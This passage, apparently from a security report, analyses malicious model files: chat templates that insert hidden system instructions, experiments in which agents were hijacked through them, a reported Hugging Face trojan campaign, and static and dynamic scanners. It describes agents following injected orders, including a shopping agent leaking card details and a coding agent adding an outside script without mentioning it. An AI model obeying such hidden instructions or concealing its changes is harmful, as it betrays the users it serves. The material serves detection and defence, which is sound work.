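| Visible in the answer | 200 | 90% | 39% to 100% |
| Hidden in an HTML comment | 200 | 81% | 50% to 100% |
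| Encoded in Base64 | 100 | 67% | 0% to 100% |

No model produced the link in any of the other three conditions, so the attack clearly works. But the rates for the hidden and encoded links are less precise than they look. All 18 rates for hidden links are multiples of 5%, and all 18 for encoded links are multiples of 20%, which would be very unlikely with 200 and 100 independent inputs, respectively. The researchers may have rounded the numbers or used far fewer distinct prompts, and in either case the paper's margins of error are too narrow.

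#### Four inference engines

Hidden instructions work in any loader that renders the file's template correctly, while a malicious template's ability to run Python depends on the loader. Fogel and colleagues repeated the experiments with three of the models on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Under attack, accuracy was between 2% and 10% in all 12 combinations of model and loader. llama.cpp's C++ interpreter doesn't protect against hidden instructions because they don't need Python.

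### Agents that use tools

A hidden instruction can do more damage if the model controls tools, because it can make the model act as well as write. Fogel and colleagues tested three models on two existing benchmarks for attacks on agents. In AgentDojo, an agent carries out tasks in simulated banking, office, Slack and travel applications while an attacker tries to make it do something else. In Agent Security Bench, the attacker tries to make the agent use a particular malicious tool. Both benchmarks normally put the attacker's text in something the agent reads, such as an email or a tool's description, but Fogel and colleagues put it in the chat template.

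| Model | AgentDojo, under attack | Agent Security Bench, original template | Agent Security Bench, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 60.9% | 1.7% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% | 17.2% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2% | 6.2% | 15.8% |

The percentages show how often the agent did what the attacker wanted. In AgentDojo, this happened in at most 0.8% of runs without the trigger. GPT-OSS-20B used the malicious tool in 33.5% of runs with the altered template and 17.2% with the original, so the alteration accounts for about half of the 33.5%.

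Qwen3-8B was much harder to hijack. It writes out its reasoning before it acts, and Fogel and colleagues read this reasoning for the AgentDojo runs in which the attack failed. They found that the model rarely refused the hidden instruction. In about 46% of these runs, it considered only the user's task. In 28%, it reached its token limit before it finished reasoning, so it took no action. In 15%, it tried to follow the instruction but got the attacker's account number wrong.

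The researchers conclude that the low rate is a side effect of how the model reasons and not a safety feature. That is fair for the runs in which the model ran out of text or mistyped a number, but a model that keeps to the user's task does protect the user, though unreliably. The comparison is also uneven, because the instructions for the other two models already included the details of the tool call, while those for Qwen3-8B did not. The researchers expect that the same help would close much of the gap.

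Most of the benchmarks' own defences had little effect. They typically mark outside text as untrusted or remind the model of its task after it reads such text, but the hidden instruction arrives as system text. Only one defence in Agent Security Bench greatly reduced the attack's success rate against Mistral-8B, from 83.0% to 36.2%, but it also left the agent unable to complete any ordinary tasks.

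Fogel and colleagues also tried the attack on two popular agent programs. A shopping agent sent invented credit card details to the researchers' server in all four runs with the trigger and in none of the three without it. When the user asked a programming agent to make an application ready for release, the agent added a link to an outside script in the web pages it built. It described its other changes but didn't mention the script. These small demonstrations show that an attack can succeed even when the user gets the result they asked for.

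### The scans and the platforms' replies

The researchers uploaded several altered GGUF files to Hugging Face and later removed them. They published a screenshot showing that a security scan of one file, a Phi-4 model, finished with no warnings. Wang and colleagues also report that Hugging Face's checks did not detect their templates.

This is no surprise, because neither JFrog's search for code nor Palo Alto Networks' sample check for security errors would flag an instruction to recommend a hotel. The scanners worked as intended, but a user who sees a clean result is unlikely to know that it doesn't cover hidden instructions.

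Fogel had reported the attack to Hugging Face in June 2025. A week later, Hugging Face replied that the issue was how its website displays chat templates, not a vulnerability. It planned no immediate changes but said it would keep the issue in mind for future designs. On the day they received the report, the developers of LM Studio, a desktop program for running models, replied that users are responsible for reviewing and downloading trusted models.

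Both companies have a point, because the loaders have no fault to fix. As with ReadFile in TensorFlow, the software carries out the instructions in the file. But users can review a template only if they can see it. According to Fogel, LM Studio loaded templates automatically and didn't show them in its list of models, and Hugging Face's website could show the template from the wrong file.

### Can a static scan find hidden instructions?

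Fogel and colleagues write that "static code analysis cannot detect" hidden instructions inserted by a chat template, because the harm comes from the meaning of the added text, not from unsafe code. They argue that a scanner would have to reason about intent.

This is too strong, and their own paper describes a static check that would work on some files. It looks for three things together in a template:

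- a loop over the messages in the conversation
- a condition that compares a user's message with a specific piece of text
- system text that the template adds when the condition is true

Harmless templates can contain any of these, so the check also looks for suspicious wording, such as a claim of authority, a web address or an order to keep something secret. The researchers say this check would have flagged both poisoned files in their evaluation, but they don't say how many harmless templates it would flag. Fogel (2026), in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, is more optimistic than the paper and says that anyone who reads a template can identify the added logic.

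c4nary already does something similar. According to PyPI, one of its rules reports a template that checks the content of a message and then adds an instruction from outside the conversation. Of the 28 repositories that c4nary's strictest rules flagged, four had templates of this kind, all apparently tests or research. One template added a link to the model's answers and told the model not to mention the hidden instructions. c4nary found it by parsing alone.

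c4nary also has less strict rules for templates that a person should review. In early tests these rules flagged 35% of templates, which shows how often harmless templates contain something unusual. The developers reduced this to 0.29%. At that rate, a collection the size of the one they surveyed would produce about 400 warnings, few enough for people to read. The rate may be higher on new models, because the developers adjusted the rules to fit the models they had already seen.

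An attacker who knows what a scanner looks for can usually write a template that has the same effect without matching the pattern.

#### What an instruction means

Fogel and colleagues are right that a scanner has trouble judging an instruction it has found. Suppose the Hotel Bellevue publishes a travel assistant for its guests. Its template could contain the same rule as Ana's, and nobody would object. A scanner can report that the template has an instruction to recommend the hotel whenever someone mentions Vienna, but it can't determine from the file whether the person running the model wants that.

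The researchers also wrote templates with harmless instructions, which mark the user's text as untrusted to make models harder to talk into giving dangerous answers. Together with a safety-oriented system message, these templates raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from about 61% to 73% across seven models. Like the attack, they add text to the prompt that the user didn't type.

A language model might be able to judge an instruction's purpose. Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether 40 templates they had altered contained malicious instructions, checking each one five times. GPT-4o flagged the altered templates in only 15 of the 200 checks and never flagged an unaltered one.

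This result is less discouraging than it looks, partly because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and current models are far more capable. The hidden instructions were also to put a text in a certain category if it contained a certain word or sentence, which might be a legitimate instruction for sorting texts. Even a careful human reviewer would need to know what the model was for to tell the difference.

In November 2026, Fogel and Omer Hofman of Fujitsu announced a scanner that combines fixed rules with a classifier trained on a large collection of templates to recognise suspicious ones. The announcement, in a conference programme from OWASP (2026), a software security non-profit, gives no error rates.

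### Comparing a template with the official one

If someone has already reviewed a chat template and found it harmless, a scanner only needs to check that the new file contains the same text.

Fogel and colleagues released a tool that extracts the main chat template from each of two GGUF files and compares the templates' SHA-256 fingerprints. If the fingerprints match, the templates are identical. Otherwise, the tool prints the added and removed lines and a similarity score.

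For Ana's model, the tool would print the few lines about Vienna and the hotel, so she wouldn't have to read the rest of the template. The comparison also works no matter how the attacker wrote the condition, because any change to the text changes the fingerprint.

This comparison requires a trustworthy original, however. Model developers often publish only the full-size weights, and other people convert these to GGUF. In the September 2026 survey of 400 popular GGUF repositories, the researchers could not compare 215 with an original. Of these, 130 either didn't name the model they came from or named one no longer on Hugging Face.

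A difference between the template inside a GGUF file and the one shown in its repository is also weak evidence of an attack. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* describes a search of about 156,000 GGUF models, done for the data analysis company Splunk in January 2026. Hodgkinson compared the templates and found that most differences were matters of style or adaptations to other software, and that none of the templates was malicious. A mismatch is therefore a reason to read the changed lines, but only what those lines do can justify rejecting the model.

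If Ana has the official template, she can also tell the loader to use it instead of the one in the file. llama.cpp's server has an option for this. The altered template then won't run, but she has to make sure that nobody starts the server without the option.

### An allowlist of reviewed templates

A public site could go further and keep an allowlist of every template that someone has reviewed. This would be a smaller job than the number of files suggests. Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates among the more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026. People who convert a model usually copy its template unchanged, so about 575 files share each template on average.

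One reviewer spending 15 minutes per template (an invented figure) could read them all in about 20 working weeks. Fogel reported about 2,600 templates in January 2026, so if both counts used the same method, about 530 more had appeared by April, or six a day. Reviewing the new ones would take about an hour and a half a day.

Collecting the templates is also practical. Hodgkinson's program downloaded only about the first 20 megabytes of each file and took about ten seconds per repository, or roughly 18 days for the whole collection. Hugging Face had also searched the templates on its own site in 2024.

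Hodgkinson ended up with about 50 templates worth inspecting, but the article doesn't explain the grouping in enough detail to reconcile this with 3,130. The larger number is safer for planning because a fingerprint allowlist has to treat any difference, even an extra space, as a new template.

#### Legitimate changes

Fogel and colleagues doubt that comparing templates with the official versions can work on a large scale. Companies often change templates for good reasons, such as to include their own system message, adjust the markers between messages or add safety rules. A tool that reports every difference from the official version would report these changes too, which the researchers believe would produce an impractical number of false positives.

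This objection applies more strongly to comparing templates with a single official one than to using an allowlist, which can contain several reviewed templates for the same model. A company that adds its own system message knows what it changed, so it can review the new template once and add its fingerprint to a private list. Unpublished templates also don't create more work for a public site.

The problem remains for templates that strangers have changed and published. A public site can't know why someone added a sentence, so it could label a new template "not yet reviewed" rather than malicious, and show how it differs from the most similar reviewed one. A user could then read five changed lines instead of 250.

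A reviewer's mistake on the allowlist would affect every file that uses the template. Having a second reviewer check the most widely used templates would reduce this risk with little extra work. The allowlist should also cover any separate templates for tool use.

Signatures could reduce the number of templates that third parties have to review. Fogel and Hofman have proposed that CycloneDX, a standard format for listing the parts of a software product, treat a chat template as a separate part that its publisher can sign. A user could then check that a template came from the model's developer and that nobody had changed it since. The user would still have to trust the developer, because a valid signature doesn't show whether the template contains hidden instructions.

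## Malicious GGUF models found on Hugging Face in November 2026

Earlier searches of Hugging Face had found hidden instructions only in chat templates that looked like tests or research. In November 2026, security researcher Düzgün reported real attacks in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026), which describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid. Düzgün published the results through Malspark, a security project, along with gguf-radar, a free scanner that detects such files.

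The attacks lasted about a week:

| November 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 and 22 | timdedid uploads three copies of one model |
| 22 and 24 | Mir2k uploads two models that contain a trojan but have harmless templates |
| 26 | Mir2k changes both templates; Düzgün scans the site |
| 27 | Düzgün publishes the findings while all five models are still online |
| 28 | first report that Hugging Face has disabled the models |

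*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) is the source for the upload dates and the removal.

By 27 November, the five models had 2,428 downloads. Düzgün's headline describes these downloads as victims, although the article points out that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) criticises the headline for this reason and adds that the number of infected computers is unknown. One person may download a model several times, and downloading these files does not infect a computer. But a company can download a model once and copy it to many machines, so 2,428 is not a firm upper limit.

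Other people have confirmed parts of the report. Cornelißen queried Hugging Face's programming interface on 29 November and found all five repositories disabled. A copy of one timdedid model was still available from Ollama's download site, and its SHA-256 fingerprint matched the one Düzgün had published for the malicious file. Faisal says Hugging Face disabled the repositories for breaching its content policy. But Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026), an article on a Japanese site about local models, still called the findings unconfirmed on 29 November because Hugging Face had made no official statement. All published descriptions of the trojan are based on Düzgün's own analysis.

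### A trojan after the last tensor

Mir2k's models were versions of Qwen3.5-9B and Inkling 2 Mini that the account advertised as "uncensored", meaning that someone had altered them to stop refusing certain requests. Each file also contained a Windows trojan, ollie, placed after the last tensor. llama.cpp and similar loaders read only the parts of the file that the tensor table points to, so the models loaded and answered normally. The trojan couldn't start by itself.

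The altered template added a system message that told the model to begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, a Windows command-line tool. If a user copied and ran the command, it extracted the trojan from the model file on the disk and started it.

According to Cornelißen's summary, ollie can steal passwords saved in browsers, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam. It also targets two cryptocurrency wallets and mines Monero when the computer is idle. Ending ollie's process crashes Windows, so Cornelißen advises people who suspect an infection to disconnect the computer from the network and leave the process alone.

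The template has no trigger, so a single test rendering would reveal the instruction. An attentive user could also notice something wrong, since even an answer about fish would begin with a computer command. The attack depended on some users trusting the model enough to run the command.

### Instructions for coding agents

The timdedid models were identical copies of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. Their files contained no trojan. If the user's latest message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction telling an agent to download and run a script from the internet.

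This could work without any action by the user, but only if the agent had permission to run commands and the model obeyed. In laboratory tests of hidden instructions, how often agents obeyed varied widely between models. In the published account of the attack mechanics, Düzgün reported no tests of this instruction on agents and could not retrieve the script, so its effects are unknown.

A static scanner has the same limit, because the script is not in the model file. It can still find the fake instruction and the web address, which is enough to reject the template. The static check described by Fogel and colleagues should also match this template, which combines a condition on the user's message with added system text. The trigger is so common that a few ordinary test questions would probably activate it.

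### Counting the bytes that belong to the model

A scanner can find the Mir2k trojan without recognising it as a program. It only has to calculate where the model's data should end and compare that with the size of the file:

```
end of model data = start of weights + largest (offset + length) of any tensor
unexplained bytes = file size - end of model data
```

A tensor's offset is its distance from the start of the weights. The scanner calculates the tensor's length from its shape and number type. For example, a tensor of 25 million 16-bit numbers takes up 50 million bytes. The scanner has to do this for every tensor, because the last one in the table may not be the farthest into the file.

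Suppose that the farthest tensor in a model has this length:

| Quantity | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Start of the weights | 6,000,000 |
| Offset of the farthest tensor | 4,000,000,000 |
| Length of that tensor | 50,000,000 |
| End of the model data (sum of the above) | 4,056,000,000 |
| Actual size of the file | 4,067,470,000 |
| Unexplained bytes | 11,470,000 |

The unexplained part is 11.47 megabytes, which is the size that Faisal gives for ollie.

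The scanner has to allow for padding. Positions in a GGUF file are rounded up to a multiple of 32 bytes unless the metadata sets a different alignment, so a harmless file may have up to 31 zero bytes after its last tensor. In this example, 4,056,000,000 is already a multiple of 32, so no padding is necessary. If the farthest tensor were ten bytes longer, 22 bytes of padding would be normal.

A scanner shouldn't accept whatever alignment the file declares, because the file's author chooses it. Local Model Watch reports that Düzgün's laboratory tests included a file with an alignment so large that its padding had room for megabytes of hidden data. A scanner can report any unusually large alignment and any padding that contains nonzero bytes.

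#### Why searching for the trojan is harder

Antivirus programs often search for the signatures of file types or known malware. Mir2k's first model contained the trojan in its ordinary form, followed by about half a megabyte of filler. A search of the whole file could find the trojan, but a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would find only filler.

Searching a whole file requires long signatures because short ones match by chance. Every Windows program begins with the letters "MZ", but any given pair of bytes appears about 60,000 times in four billion random bytes. Weights aren't quite random, but a scanner that reported every such pair would still be useless.

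Mir2k compressed the trojan in the second model with Deflate, the method that ZIP files use. Deflate replaces repeated sequences with references to earlier ones and gives common values shorter codes, so the program's original byte patterns disappear. Mir2k also left out the header that usually identifies compressed data. Counting the unexplained bytes still works because the count doesn't depend on what those bytes contain, and a compressed trojan is still far larger than 31 bytes.

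According to Faisal, antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the live files when Düzgün tested them. Hugging Face's own virus scan may not have covered them all. Cisco, which supplies the scanning engine, says its service scans every public file on the site, but Cornelißen says that Hugging Face's documentation limits the scan to files under 2 GB. A model with nine billion weights exceeds this limit even at two bits per weight. The trailing data check can handle large files because it needs only the file's size and the information at its start, so Düzgün's scan did not have to download the 2.56 million gigabytes of weights in the GGUF repositories.

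#### Why safetensors loaders refuse such files

Safetensors, a common format for weights, does not allow trailing data. Its header gives the start and end of each tensor, and the loader rejects the file unless the tensors exactly fill the space after the header. A model file with a program appended to it would therefore fail to load.

The developers of GGUF loaders could add the same rule. It would protect users who never scan their files, although it might reject some harmless files with leftover bytes from a faulty conversion. It would not stop hidden instructions in chat templates, which safetensors models also have, in a separate file.

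Neither the rule nor the count can detect data hidden inside the tensors. One of Düzgün's laboratory examples hid data in compressed weights. GGUF can store weights in blocks, and the loader multiplies the numbers in each block by a shared scale. If the scale is zero, all the weights in the block come out as zero, whatever the numbers are. A scanner can look for blocks with a zero scale and nonzero numbers, but it has to read the weights to do so. Earlier research cited by Düzgün hid malware in the least significant bits of ordinary weights. That changes the values so little that a scanner may need a trusted copy of the model for comparison.

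### Five malicious models among 226,310 repositories

Both Faisal and Local Model Watch say the scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories. The figure is plausible, since c4nary's survey covered 192,032. With only five malicious models in the scan, even a very accurate rule will produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose that a rule detects all five and wrongly reports 0.1% of harmless repositories. It will then report about 231 repositories, of which 226 are harmless. These are the results for several false positive rates:

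| False positive rate | False alarms | Chance that a reported repository is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,263 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 226 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 23 | 18% |
| 0.001% | 2 | 69% |

A large site could have someone review all 226 false alarms. At 15 minutes each, this would take one person about seven working days. But if the site blocked every reported model automatically, it would block about 45 harmless models for each malicious one.

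The number of false alarms also depends on what the scanner checks. Düzgün's scan parsed 572,184 chat templates, so a false positive rate of 0.1% per template would produce about 572 false alarms. Many would come from copies of the same template, so a reviewer could dismiss them together.

A scanner could reduce false alarms by reporting only files that break two rules, such as one for trailing data and one for hidden instructions. If each rule wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless repositories, independently of the other, both would flag only one harmless repository in a million. Among 226,310 repositories, that would probably produce no false alarms. But requiring both would miss the three timdedid models, which have no trailing data, and would have missed the Mir2k models until their templates changed. It makes more sense to report files that break either rule and list those that break both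 first.

A model's description is much weaker evidence. All five malicious models were advertised as uncensored or similar, but Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with such tags in July 2026 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). If the number was similar in November, a rule that flagged them all would be correct in about one case in 1,300.

Some rules may already be accurate enough for a collection of this size. c4nary's strictest rules also produced no false positives in an audit of about 185,000 models, more than 130,000 of them with templates, according to *Canary*, a web page about the scanner. By a standard approximation, a rule that produces no errors in n independent cases has a true error rate below 3/n, with 95% confidence. Here that limit is about 0.002%, or about five false alarms in 226,310 repositories. The real rate could be higher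 because the developers had already tuned the rules on real models.

The trailing data check should also cause few false alarms, since there is no obvious reason for a harmless model to contain 11 million bytes that its loader never reads. A defender can reject such a file without finding out what the bytes are.

### Scanning again after each change

The Mir2k models gave different results on different days:

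| Model | Template check | Trailing data check |
|---|---|---|
| Mir2k, before 26 November | nothing to report | reports hidden data |
| Mir2k, after the change | reports the instruction | reports hidden data |
| timdedid | reports the instruction | nothing to report |

A company that checked only the template on 24 November would have approved both Mir2k models. If it recorded the approval under the model's name and later downloaded the model again, it would have received a file with the same name and weights but the new template, without another check.

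The account also prepared for later attacks. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) says that Mir2k created 12 empty repositories on 22 November, named after models that people expected to be released. A clean scan of an empty repository doesn't show whether files uploaded later are safe.

Cornelißen recommends recording the exact version of an approved model and its SHA-256 fingerprint, then giving everyone in the company that file, preferably from an internal server. The company should scan each new version before replacing the approved one. A matching fingerprint shows only that the file is the one the company scanned, so any attack the scan missed will still be in it.

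Hugging Face scans files for viruses at each commit, but a changed file can be available before its scan result is. Hugging Face says that a file without a label may be waiting for a scan or its scan may have failed. A missing warning therefore doesn't mean that the current version has passed a scan.

Local Model Watch reports that the five models had 1,502 downloads at the time of the scan and 926 more by the next day. The two Mir2k models accounted for 1,946 of the 2,428 total, so at least 1,020 of their downloads came before the scan. Some of these copies date from before the template changed, and they contain the trojan without the instruction that helps start it. Their owners would see nothing unusual in the model's answers.

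Disabling a repository doesn't remove copies that have already been downloaded, and a company that scans only new downloads won't find them. It should also rescan its existing models whenever its scanner gets an important new rule, such as the trailing data check. Cornelißen advises searching servers, caches and internal collections by fingerprint, because someone may have renamed a file.

gguf-radar can check such files without running the model, and it can build a new GGUF file with the same weights but without the hidden data. Düzgün both reported the attacks and wrote the tool, so an outside test would be useful. Cornelißen had not tested it and suggested reading the code first and running it in isolation. The trailing data check itself is simple enough for a company to write and test on its own.

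### Malformed files and the flaws in llama.cpp

A scanner that checks a GGUF file's structure can also protect the loader from some of its own bugs. *DEF CON 34* (Underhill, 2026) reports that researchers presented ten flaws in llama.cpp at the hacker conference of that name in August 2026. The flaws concern memory safety, which means keeping a program from reading or writing outside the memory reserved for a particular purpose. Such flaws can crash a program or reveal private data, and some let an attacker run code. If the flaw is in the code that opens model files, a malformed file can exploit it without containing a trojan or a malicious template.

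*Security Research*, a page on Hugging Face, also describes GGUF files of this sort. In one file, a tensor has a dimension of zero, which makes the loader divide by zero and crash. Another declares a tensor so large that the calculation of its size overflows and wraps around to a small number, so the loader reserves too little memory.

A file can also declare that a string or list is far longer than the file itself. *GGUF Python Reader*, another page on Hugging Face, reports that llama.cpp's C++ code limits these lengths but its Python library did not, so a 44-byte file could make the library use too much memory or run for a very long time. A scanner that uses such a library could fail when it checks such a file.

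*Bleeding Llama* (Suiche, 2026) describes CVE-2026-7482, a flaw in how Ollama processes GGUF files. The flaw leaks data from Ollama's memory through an out-of-bounds read, meaning that the program reads past the end of the memory it should use. One way to cause such a read is to declare a tensor longer than the data in the file.

A scanner can detect all of these contradictions with simple comparisons:

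| Problem in the file | Possible effect on a loader | What the scanner checks |
|---|---|---|
| A dimension of zero | crash | every dimension is at least 1 |
| A tensor of impossible size | too little memory reserved | the calculated size fits in the file |
| Text or a list of impossible length | memory exhausted or endless work | the declared length fits in the rest of the file |
| A tensor that extends past the end of the file | private memory leaked | the tensor's end is within the file |
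| Two tensors that overlap | wrong weights or a crash | each tensor has its own range of bytes |

The scanner has to make these comparisons before it reserves memory for anything the file declares, and its own arithmetic must not overflow. If a file uses a number type the scanner doesn't know, the scanner can't calculate the tensor's length and should report an incomplete scan.

These checks work even against undiscovered flaws, as long as the attack needs a file that contradicts itself. They can't help with bugs that a well-formed file can trigger, such as one in the code that processes an unusual but valid vocabulary. Users need an updated loader for those bugs.

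## Running the model instead of reading it

A static scanner can't always determine which file a SavedModel will open, because the model may build the path as it runs. Dynamic analysis runs the model in an isolated environment and records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. The call to open a file includes the finished path. A program needs system calls to open a file, contact a server or start another program, whether its instructions come from Python bytecode, a TensorFlow graph or a flaw in the loader.

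Ali and Case built ModelShield, a dynamic scanner that supports 36 file formats, including Keras, SavedModel and ONNX.

### How ModelShield watches a model

ModelShield analyses a model in five steps:

1. It identifies the format, chooses one of five prepared Python environments and makes up a suitable input, such as a random image for an image classifier.
2. It wraps the framework's loading and prediction functions. Each wrapper labels the current thread (one of the sequences of work inside a program) with an identifier and the phase, then calls the original function.
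3. It runs the model in a separate process with limits on processor time and memory.
4. A monitor inside the Linux kernel records each system call, along with the file path or network address and the thread's label. New threads and processes inherit the label.
5. It compares the records for each phase with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour.

A pattern is an ordered list of actions. One pattern for credential theft matches a model that opens an SSH private key, reads it, connects to an outside address and sends data. Some patterns also require the number of bytes sent to roughly match the number read, allowing for encodings such as Base64, which makes data a third larger. ModelShield usually ignores a model that only reads a sensitive file, because frameworks sometimes read such files for ordinary reasons.

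Loading one model can cause thousands of system calls, most of them from the framework. An earlier detector, DynaHug, illustrates the problem. Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun (2026), in *Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors*, trained it to recognise the system calls that harmless PyTorch models usually make while loading. When Ali and Case tested DynaHug on 336 files, it flagged all of them as malicious, including 252 harmless ones. But they used a version trained only on text-generation models, whereas Nambiar and colleagues intended a separate version for each kind of task.

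ModelShield's labels separate loading from inference and exclude unrelated programs. They separate the model from its framework less well, because TensorFlow's own system calls during a prediction can come from the same labelled thread as the model's. If a call has no label and ModelShield can't trace its origin, it assigns the call to the model under test.

### The four TensorAbuse attacks

ModelShield detected all four attacks by Zhu and colleagues, which misuse standard TensorFlow operators:

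| Attack | Main evidence that ModelShield recorded |
|---|---|
| File leak | the model read an SSH private key, connected to a server and sent data |
| IP exposure | the model connected to a server and sent data |
| Code execution | the model created a script in the folder for temporary files |
| Shell access | the model wrote to the folder for SSH keys and connected to a server |

ModelShield also reported that the IP exposure attack had stolen hardware information, because the process read the Linux file describing the processor before connecting to the server. The attack doesn't need to read any file, so TensorFlow probably read this one to identify the hardware it was running on. The connection is still a good reason to report the model, but an analyst shouldn't treat ModelShield's description of an attack as proof of the attacker's intent.

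#### Should the static scanners' warnings count?

ModelScan flagged the file leak and shell access attacks because of their remote-call operators. ModelAudit flagged all four attacks because of checkpoint operators such as SaveV2. But both scanners gave the same findings for harmless models with the same operators, so Ali and Case counted no detections for either.

This is fair to ModelAudit because ordinary models with weights also contain SaveV2. A proposed change to ModelAudit in Promptfoo's repository lists SaveV2 and three related operators as common in harmless models.

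It is harsher on ModelScan. Any check for an operator's presence will report a harmless model that contains it, so no presence check could have passed this test. The more important figure is how many harmless models contain a remote-call operator, which Ali and Case don't give. It is probably small, since few models have a reason to call a function on another computer. Nabeel and Starov call the open use of TensorFlow's file and network functions "a conspicuous red flag". A company that rejected every model with a ModelScan warning would have avoided two of the four attacks.

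The scoring is also inconsistent with the rest of the paper. In a test on pickle-based files, Ali and Case credited ModelScan with 75 detections and listed its 16 false positives separately. The same method would have given ModelScan two detections out of four here and ModelAudit four out of four, though ModelAudit's false positive rate would have made its score worthless. Instead, the results show a dash for both, as they do for scanners that can't read a SavedModel at all.

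### What ModelShield missed, and what it costs

The pickle-based files came from the PickleBall dataset, which other researchers had assembled to test a safer way of loading pickles. ModelShield reported none of the 252 harmless files but only 47 of the 84 malicious ones. It missed the other 37 for these reasons:

| Reason | Files |
|---|---|
| The code ran but did nothing harmful, such as printing a message | 23 |
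| The code needed Python packages that were not installed | 5 |
| The code was for Windows | 4 |
| The code stopped with an error or needed a missing file | 4 |
| The file was harmless and had the wrong label | 1 |

After Ali and Case installed the missing packages, ModelShield detected those five files too. Many of the 23 files in the first row are harmless demonstrations that a file can run code. Whether they count as misses depends on the purpose of the scan. Someone deciding whether to trust a publisher would want to know about them, because code that prints a message could just as easily have deleted something.

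Static scanners found more of these files but raised more false alarms. ModelAudit detected 82 of the 84 malicious files and wrongly flagged 91 of the 252 harmless ones. Chhabria, who works on ModelAudit, says it had no false positives on thousands of real models. The results may differ because they come from different versions of the scanner or different kinds of model. A company should measure the false positive rate on its own models before relying on either figure.

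A second check used 10,000 models from Hugging Face. The static scanners together flagged 565, and manual inspection confirmed that eight of these were malicious. ModelShield detected five of the eight. Two of the others crashed the framework before their code ran, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing more. Eight models are too few for a reliable detection rate, and the check could not have found an attack that all the static scanners missed.

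The model that only read a file is relevant to ONNX because an external data path can load a private file into a tensor without a network connection. ModelShield's patterns would probably miss this, but a static scanner can detect a path that points outside the model's folder.

Excluding download time, ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model, compared with about 2.4 seconds for ModelScan and ModelAudit, and finished 90% of its scans within 35.5 seconds. At its average speed, one copy of ModelShield can process about 4,856 models a day. Hugging Face had almost 3.3 million public model repositories in November 2026, so scanning one model from each would take one copy about 674 days, or 23 copies about a month. A large site could afford this, but Ali and Case limited files to 5 GB, which excludes many language models.

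### A list of expected actions

ModelShield's patterns are a kind of denylist, since someone has to describe each harmful behaviour in advance. Ali and Case also gave GPT-5.5 the records of 10,000 models that ModelShield had labelled harmless. GPT-5.5 found one that ran an outside command, and they added a pattern for it.

In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio and colleagues use an allowlist. Keras models do very different calculations but make much the same requests to the operating system. A defender can therefore list the expected requests for each framework and lifecycle phase, then report any others.

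The researchers' program, RE-MOAT, has such lists for loading and inference in Keras and PyTorch, and for inference in TensorFlow. To make them, the researchers ran 600 harmless models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face. Before adding an action to a list, they checked by hand that an attacker couldn't abuse it. Each list has between four and 21 entries. RE-MOAT finishes starting the framework before it begins recording, which removes much of the noise.

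Digregorio and colleagues then tested RE-MOAT on 31 attacks, without any rules for particular flaws:

| Kind of attack | Attacks | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| TensorAbuse, in SavedModel | 4 | 4 |
| Seven published Keras flaws | 22 | 22 |
| TFSMLayer, the Keras layer that loads a SavedModel | 4 | 4 |
| A PyTorch flaw | 1 | 1 |

The Keras attacks include the function used as a layer (CVE-2025-1550), which one of Hugging Face's static scanners had missed weeks after its publication. RE-MOAT needed no information about how that attack worked, because opening a command shell is not on the list of expected actions. The researchers turned off safe mode for these tests. Otherwise, Keras might have blocked a malicious file, and RE-MOAT would have had nothing to record.

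The 31 attacks exploit ten different weaknesses, but each is aimed at one of the same four goals as TensorAbuse, sometimes only in part. Since RE-MOAT examines only effects, the test is strong evidence that the weakness exploited doesn't matter, but weaker evidence about harmful actions outside those four goals.

In a larger test, RE-MOAT loaded 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face and flagged 23, all of which were malicious. The researchers excluded another 10,815 files, mainly because the models needed extra packages. The test covered only loading, so it would have missed attacks that run only when the model receives an input. Nobody checked by hand whether the unflagged files were harmless.

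The allowlist also helped the researchers discover the danger in TFSMLayer, when RE-MOAT reported unusual file access by harmless models that used the layer. They told the Keras developers, who already knew of the problem internally.

ModelShield tends to ignore a model that only reads a private file. An allowlist can detect such a model, but it would probably also report a classifier that reads labels.txt. The report would include the exact path, even if the model built it at run time, but a person would still have to decide whether the model should read that file.

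### How much of this concerns the four formats

All 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found in spring 2026 used pickle or other Python-related formats. Nineteen were plain pickle files, nine were PyTorch files, seven used Joblib (a Python library for saving objects), four used NumPy's array formats, and the other two used Dill and scikit-learn. One of the 41 has "keras" in its name but used the pickle format. ModelShield found another 105 malicious models by August, but the paper doesn't give their formats.

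| Format | ModelShield | RE-MOAT |
|---|---|---|
| Keras | no test attacks; no malicious models found | detected 26 test attacks; an unknown share of the 77,974 files |
| SavedModel | detected four test attacks; no malicious models found | detected the same four; no files from Hugging Face |
| ONNX | no test attacks; no malicious models found | not supported |
| GGUF | not supported | not supported |

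ModelShield apparently raised no false alarms on the roughly 5,700 ONNX, TensorFlow and Keras models in the large scan. About 3.1% of the 145,000 models scanned were ONNX files and 0.8% were TensorFlow or Keras files. Ali and Case say in *The Model Is the Malware*, a conference poster about the same scan, that they confirmed all detections by hand. None of the detections was in these formats. However, it is unclear how many of the 5,700 models loaded and ran successfully, and a model that fails to load can't cause a false alarm.

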